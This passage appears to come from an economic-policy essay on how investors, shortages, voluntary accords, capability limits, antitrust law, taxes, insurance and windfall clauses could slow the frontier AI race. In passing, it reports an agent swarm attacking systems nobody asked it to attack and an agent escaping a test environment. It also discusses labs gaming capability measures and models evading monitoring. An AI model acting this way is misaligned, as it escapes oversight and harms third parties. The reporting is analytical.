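Investors can slow the race without anyone planning it, by charging more for credit. If this added 25% to the cost of every data center, the firms in the table would build 20% less. BIS saw some AI firms paying slightly higher rates in mid-2026, but the increase was far too small to have that effect.

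A credit squeeze would hit the labs before the hyperscalers. If two of the four firms dropped out, total spending would fall from 300 to 200, but each remaining firm would spend 100 instead of 75. Lenders also care mainly about whether a borrower can repay, which has little to do with whether its models might harm third parties. A lab that runs short of cash may cut safety research first, since customers notice a weaker model sooner than a less thoroughly tested one.

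Shareholders can push developers toward caution or toward speed. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described a leaked prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing that set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The warning gives investors little reason to sell, even if they believe it, because each would bear only a tiny part of the harm and would bear it with or without the shares. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would delay its own listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", which suggests he expected public shareholders to press for speed. Meanwhile, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

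Large index funds own shares in all four hyperscalers and gain nothing when one takes customers from another, so in principle they should want less racing. But they have little power to push for it at Alphabet and Meta, where the founders control most of the votes.

### Shortages of chips and power

A shortage of chips or power limits every developer at once, whether or not they trust each other. Prices rise until demand matches supply, so the suppliers collect the extra money. But a shortage limits total capacity, not how firms use it, so a lab in a close race can keep training at full speed by taking chips away from customers or safety research.

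Shortages can also lead companies to overcommit, as BIS warned. A company that needs 100 units of capacity and expects its supplier to deliver only half of any order will order 200. If its rivals do the same, total orders will be twice the real demand. When the supplier expands to fill them, each company will receive twice what it needs. Something similar happened to the network equipment maker Cisco. Its customers placed duplicate orders during a shortage and then no longer needed them, and in 2001 Cisco wrote off more than $2 billion of inventory.

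Long contracts make the problem worse. Suppose data center space rents for 10 a year during a three-year shortage and 6 a year afterward. A company would like to sign for three years and then renew at the lower price, but a landlord with a queue of customers can insist on ten years, and a company that fears missing out will agree. It overpays by 4 a year for the last seven years, or 28 in total. It also owes the rent whether or not it uses the space, so it will keep the machines running as long as they earn more than they cost to run. The shortage slows the race this year but leaves companies with more capacity and more debt in later years.

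Investors and shortages can restrain developers, but they don't reduce the reward for being first. These restraints can also disappear quickly because they depend on market conditions that nobody chose for the sake of safety.

### The calls for pacing

On 28 July 2026 employees of the leading labs published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to slow AI development deliberately. The letter described the problem in terms close to those of a contest model, saying that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". It had 1,134 signatories at first (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and more than 1,300 by late September, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Anthropic's Jared Kaplan.

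The letter asked for the option to slow down. On 12 September Dario Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), arguing that developers should start slowing down now. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The other was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it well.

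His plan has three steps. First, each developer gives outside evaluators the same kind of ongoing access that employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents, much as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Second, developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step alone and has since begun working with such evaluators.

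Firms race partly because they can't see what their rivals are doing internally, and embedded evaluators address that. But evaluators don't change the reward for being first, and Anthropic has made any slowdown conditional on others slowing down too. According to Lawfare, it had earlier written that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner". Slowing down if rivals verifiably do the same is close to the strategy that sustains pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

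### The White House accord

The heads of five AI developers and a chip maker signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The signatories, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists them, were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. They agreed to four layers of controls and audits:

- Internal controls to monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, both in training and after release.
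- An internal team to check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator to make its own assessment of the controls.
- An independent committee of the board of directors to receive reports from everyone above.

The companies also promised to meet regularly to set standards. The accord is voluntary and includes no penalties. President Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated it as sufficient.

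Outside audits could make careless development harder to hide from a company's own directors. But the auditors only check whether controls work, while the companies decide how strict they should be. The accord doesn't limit speed, so Gan expects it to slow the labs very little. It does give the companies a regular place to discuss common limits, and OpenAI soon proposed one.

### A limit measured by perplexity

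In late November Pachocki suggested that the whole industry adopt limits on its models (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, turned this into a proposal with two principles. The first is that there should be limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, and that these can loosen as safety methods improve. The second is that no lab should pass a limit until it has shown that its safeguards are good enough.

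They suggest using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers train a model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. Suppose the model gives the correct next words in a three-word passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The product of these is 1/64, and its cube root is 1/4. Perplexity is one divided by that, or 4, so the model is as uncertain on average as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity. Researchers often use the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which is about 1.39 here.

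Labs keep finding ways to train better models with the same chips, so a fixed limit on computing power would allow more capable models every year. A limit on perplexity would avoid this problem, at least for the part of a model's ability that comes from pretraining.

Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and said he was eager to work on shared measures, but he saw three drawbacks to using loss as a limit. The first is that loss does not capture reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to write code and solve problems. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports his examples, which use a combined capability score.

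| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About the same as o1 | 127 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |
| o3 | Higher than GPT-4.5 | 149 |

A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's own figures show little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. A limit set just beyond GPT-4 might have allowed nearly everything OpenAI released in that time.

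Kaplan's second objection is that the measure is easy to game. With almost no downside, a lab could change how it trains a model so that the loss looks worse while the model is just as capable. Mowshowitz adds that scores are hard to compare between models that divide text into pieces differently. Third, a limit on pretraining would push labs into more reinforcement learning, as the limit on battleships pushed navies into building cruisers. Kaplan thinks reinforcement learning carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for this stage and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents.

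He would also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. These measures are closer to what makes a model dangerous, but they are harder to take. A lab could train a model to do badly on them too. Each company has reason to favor a measure on which its rivals would reach the limit first.

OpenAI's proposal has larger gaps than the flaws in its yardstick. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a lab that broke the limit. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from a test environment. This shows some willingness to bear a loss, but a single pause after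 an accident is much easier than accepting a lasting limit.

If the labs did enforce such a limit, a lab that reached it could move ahead only by showing that its safeguards work, so the quickest way to win would be through safety research. But the reward for being first would also give labs an equally strong reason to look for a way to pass the test without being safe.

### Why rivals may not simply agree

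Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. As Lawfare explains, courts treat the most blatant ones, such as price fixing, as illegal without asking about their effects. They judge most others under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A pact among labs to halt some kinds of development is hard to classify because it resembles an agreement to restrict output but has a purpose most cartels lack.

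Older cases suggest that a good purpose may not be enough to justify an agreement between competitors under antitrust law. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the largest American car makers for agreeing to hold back equipment that reduced pollution, and they settled. In 1978 an engineering society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that defense because Congress had already decided in favor of competition. Labs that defended a slowdown by saying that competition makes AI dangerous would be making an argument like the society's.

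A lawsuit is already testing whether AI companies can legally agree to slow down. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI*, reports that four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued on 18 September, six days after Amodei published his essay and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly supported its proposals. The plaintiffs say that the four companies made such an agreement and that subscribers will get less for their money, but they accept that each company is free to slow down by itself.

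Public support for an idea is weak evidence of an agreement, but the case shows how little room the companies have to coordinate. Antitrust law allows a firm to watch its rivals and respond, as the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model do. The legal risk is greater when one firm announces that it will slow down if its rivals do, and they reply that they agree. In *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026), Stan notes that Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need a waiver, while Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for one.

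The existing ways to get antitrust protection are poorly suited to cooperation on AI safety. According to Just Security, the notification procedure for joint research, which was available to chip makers in SEMATECH's time, generally requires a formal contract that AI safety work often lacks. The antitrust agencies can give advance opinions, but these often take months. The agencies also withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors. In February 2026, they asked for public comments on new ones, according to the Mercatus Center.

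The U.S. Senate's proposed *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would exempt companies from antitrust law when they share information or make agreements solely to reduce certain security risks, such as tampering with a model or copying its abilities. That could protect labs that warn each other about an attack, but it probably would not cover an agreement to limit how capable models may become. Congress would have to exempt such limits explicitly. To keep the exemption from covering a cartel, it could require government approval of each limit, forbid discussion of prices or customers, and set an expiry date.

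The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) shows that lawyers disagree about whether a special exemption is necessary. A simpler route is for the government to set the limit itself, because the companies then only have to obey it and need no agreement with each other. Rivals may lawfully lobby for such a rule together, which is roughly what the signatories of the July letter did.

### Who gains from a slower race

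Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together. The administration accuses the companies of seeking protection from competitors. Karpf (2026) makes a related objection to Amodei in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* Karpf agrees that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but argues that Anthropic shouldn't set the pace because it is currently winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Amodei already faced the same suspicion in June, when he called for mandatory testing, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

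The first table partly supports the critics. A cap on spending raises each firm's profit from 25 to 62.5, so the firms would want it even if AI were perfectly safe. Their enthusiasm for pacing is therefore weak evidence that AI is dangerous.

The form of the limit determines whether pacing protects the leader. Suppose one lab is two steps ahead of another and each moves two steps a year, so the leader is a year ahead. If a rule halves everyone's speed, the two-step gap takes two years to cross, and the leader is better protected. If the rule sets a ceiling at the leader's present level, the follower catches up within a year. Likewise, in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, the leader waits while a firm that is behind races until it catches up.

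A common ceiling is therefore much harder to dismiss as a trick by the leader. It would still favor established labs as a group over newcomers if every developer had to pay for evaluators and audits before selling anything. Public funding for those checks, or an exemption for models well below the ceiling, would reduce that advantage.

### Rules in Europe and the United States

A public rule binds even companies that would never sign a voluntary pledge, so a careful lab no longer has to fear careless rivals in the same market. The EU's AI Act, which comes closest to such a rule, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models itself, restrict their availability in the European market or withdraw them from it, and fine a developer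 up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Alphabet's revenue was about $400 billion in 2025, so the largest possible fine would be around $12 billion, or about 6% of the company's expected capital investment in 2026. Losing access to European customers would be a stronger threat. The act penalizes carelessness but doesn't limit how fast a lab may advance. It also exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, so it places fewer limits on models used only inside a lab, which is where a secret lead would begin.

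American rules are weaker. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety policies and report critical incidents. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about what Meta spends on capital investment every four minutes. In Congress, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in September 2025 that would bar companies from releasing advanced models that haven't gone through a federal testing program, with fines of at least $1 million a day. Such a requirement would remove the advantage of skipping tests, but labs could still race to have the next model ready.

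*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) goes further, proposing five principles for federal law. Three of them cover risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. The other two would limit speed, one by preventing AI from improving itself without human control and the other by pacing the frontier as a whole. Only these two would directly stop a lab from gaining by going faster, and they also depend most on an agreed measure of progress. The dispute over perplexity shows that there is still no such agreement.

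### The foreign rival

The usual objection to any national limit is that China would overtake the country that adopted it. Amodei thinks stopping AI development would be wrong, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, and he wants to keep the export controls that restrict China's access to advanced chips. In his plan, a lead over China would let American labs slow down. This matches the preemption models, in which a leader can safely wait if its rival is far enough behind.

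A lead over China would let American labs slow down only for a limited time. If they were six months ahead and stopped, Chinese labs could catch up in about six months, or sooner if they learned from American models. If the American labs instead continued at half speed, the lead would last about a year. To slow down for longer without falling behind, the United States would need China to slow down too.

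The US and Chinese governments have made a small start. During a Chinese state visit in September 2026, the White House announced a hotline for reporting AI incidents and encouraged further cooperation. Governments can't use a hotline to verify what a lab is training, and the steps announced so far don't limit how fast labs develop AI. The hotline could still help indirectly, because both governments would learn about accidents that companies might prefer to hide. If those accidents convinced both governments that the danger was high, each would have more reason to slow down for its own sake. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to competition between the two countries as well as between firms.

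The objection that foreign rivals would catch up is much stronger against a long American pause than against a modest slowdown or a testing requirement. A few weeks of extra testing would use up little of a lead of several months.

### Taxing computing power

A government could make speed more expensive by taxing the computing power that labs use to make models more capable. At a tax rate of 100%, the four firms in the first table would use half as many resources, and the government would collect 150, which it could spend on safety research. Each firm would still expect to earn 25, because the tax would raise every firm's costs together and none would fall behind.

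This no longer holds if a rival is not subject to the tax. Suppose two firms compete for a prize of 400, and only one pays the tax.

| | Untaxed | Both taxed at 100% | Only the first firm taxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First firm's resources | 100 | 50 | 44 |
| Second firm's resources | 100 | 50 | 89 |
| First firm's chance of winning | 50% | 50% | 33% |
| First firm's expected profit | 100 | 100 | 44 |

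Taxing only one firm still slows the race, because its untaxed rival doesn't need to spend as much to stay ahead. But the taxed firm's profit falls by more than half, so companies with foreign competitors would strongly oppose a national tax, and some would move their training abroad.

A tax on all computing power would also make safety research more expensive. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Mckay Jensen, Nicholas Emery-Xu and Robert Trager, 2023) models developers that divide their spending between performance and safety. It finds that when the developers are alike, a higher price for computing power makes disaster less likely only if performance grows faster with spending than safety does. In that case, a tax that shrinks both budgets holds back dangerous abilities more than the work of controlling them.

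A large enough subsidy to one developer can make a disaster as unlikely as the government wishes, because that developer no longer has to cut corners to stay ahead. But subsidizing a developer that is only slightly more cautious than its rivals often makes a disaster more likely. One likely reason is that a modest subsidy can make the race closer without giving any developer a secure lead.

Combining a tax on capability research with a subsidy for safety research avoids some of these problems. In Gan's model, more productive safety research leads labs to speed up, and the tax could prevent that. But the government would have to tell the two kinds of research apart, and every lab would have a reason to call its work safety research.

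The tax could also make labs account for the harm that each extra unit of computing power does to others, if the government set it equal to that harm. Labs in Gan's model ignore most of this harm, so the right tax might be very high, but nobody has a reliable estimate of it. A tax set by guesswork would still slow the race, but it would not reduce the reward for being first, and it would tax careful and careless labs alike.

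### Liability and insurance

Liability, unlike a tax, targets careless labs. Its main weakness is that a company can't pay more than it owns, which lawyers call being judgment-proof. Suppose a lab is worth 100 and could cause an accident that costs other people 1,000. The chance of the accident is 3% if the lab is careless and 1% if it is careful, and care costs 5. Care reduces the expected harm to others by 20. But the lab can lose only 100 in an accident, so care reduces its own expected loss by only 2. That is less than care costs, so the lab will choose to be careless.

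Insurance can fix this. If the lab must buy cover for the full 1,000 and the insurer charges for the actual risk, the premium is 30 for a careless lab and 10 for a careful one. Taking care then costs the lab 5 but cuts its premium by 20. The insurance has to be compulsory because carelessness costs an uninsured lab only 3 on average, so it would never buy this cover voluntarily.

The insurer must be able to tell a careful lab from a careless one. If it charges everyone 30, a lab saves nothing by being careful and has less reason to take care than it had without insurance. Economists call this moral hazard. Trout argues that insurers reduce harm overall only when their efforts to limit moral hazard, such as inspections, safety standards and refusing to cover the worst risks, outweigh the carelessness that insurance encourages. Insurers have sometimes failed at this, for example by charging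 too little to win customers.

For frontier AI, Trout therefore favors an insurance requirement that covers only catastrophes and leads to a single specialized insurer, ideally a mutual, which its customers own. The developers would then pay for each other's disasters and have good reason to inspect each other. Trout would also forbid a company from meeting the requirement with an insurer that it alone owns, because the company would still bear the risk itself. A broader requirement that included everyday accidents would do less good, since customers already punish companies for many of those.

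Rivals could also use a single insurer to coordinate, or to keep newcomers out by overcharging them, so it would need public supervision. The insurer would have no history of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a fair price. Insurance makes labs take harm to others into account, but only up to the limit of the cover. It doesn't address a disaster so large that nobody could pay for it, and it doesn't reduce the reward for winning.

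### Sharing the prize

Only the measure in the second row of the first table reduces that reward. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause, under which an AI developer promises to give away part of its profits if they ever become enormous. They had in mind annual profits of around 1% of world output, which is now more than $1 trillion. The promise costs a developer nothing today, which makes it easier to accept than a tax.

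If every firm pledged to give away half the prize, each would spend half as much trying to win it. In the model by Bova and colleagues, such a pledge also increases safety. But a clause that applies only to gigantic profits would leave firms competing just as hard for ordinary ones. It also wouldn't reduce the prestige or political power of being first, which some founders may want more than money.

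A pledge by one firm alone works much like a tax on that firm alone. If a lab gives up half the prize and an otherwise equal rival gives up nothing, the lab spends less than half as much as before and its chance of winning falls from 50% to 33%. Investors would also prefer the rival. OpenAI's history suggests this pressure is real. In 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they had put in, with the rest going to its nonprofit parent. It removed the cap in 2025, when it restructured to make raising money easier.
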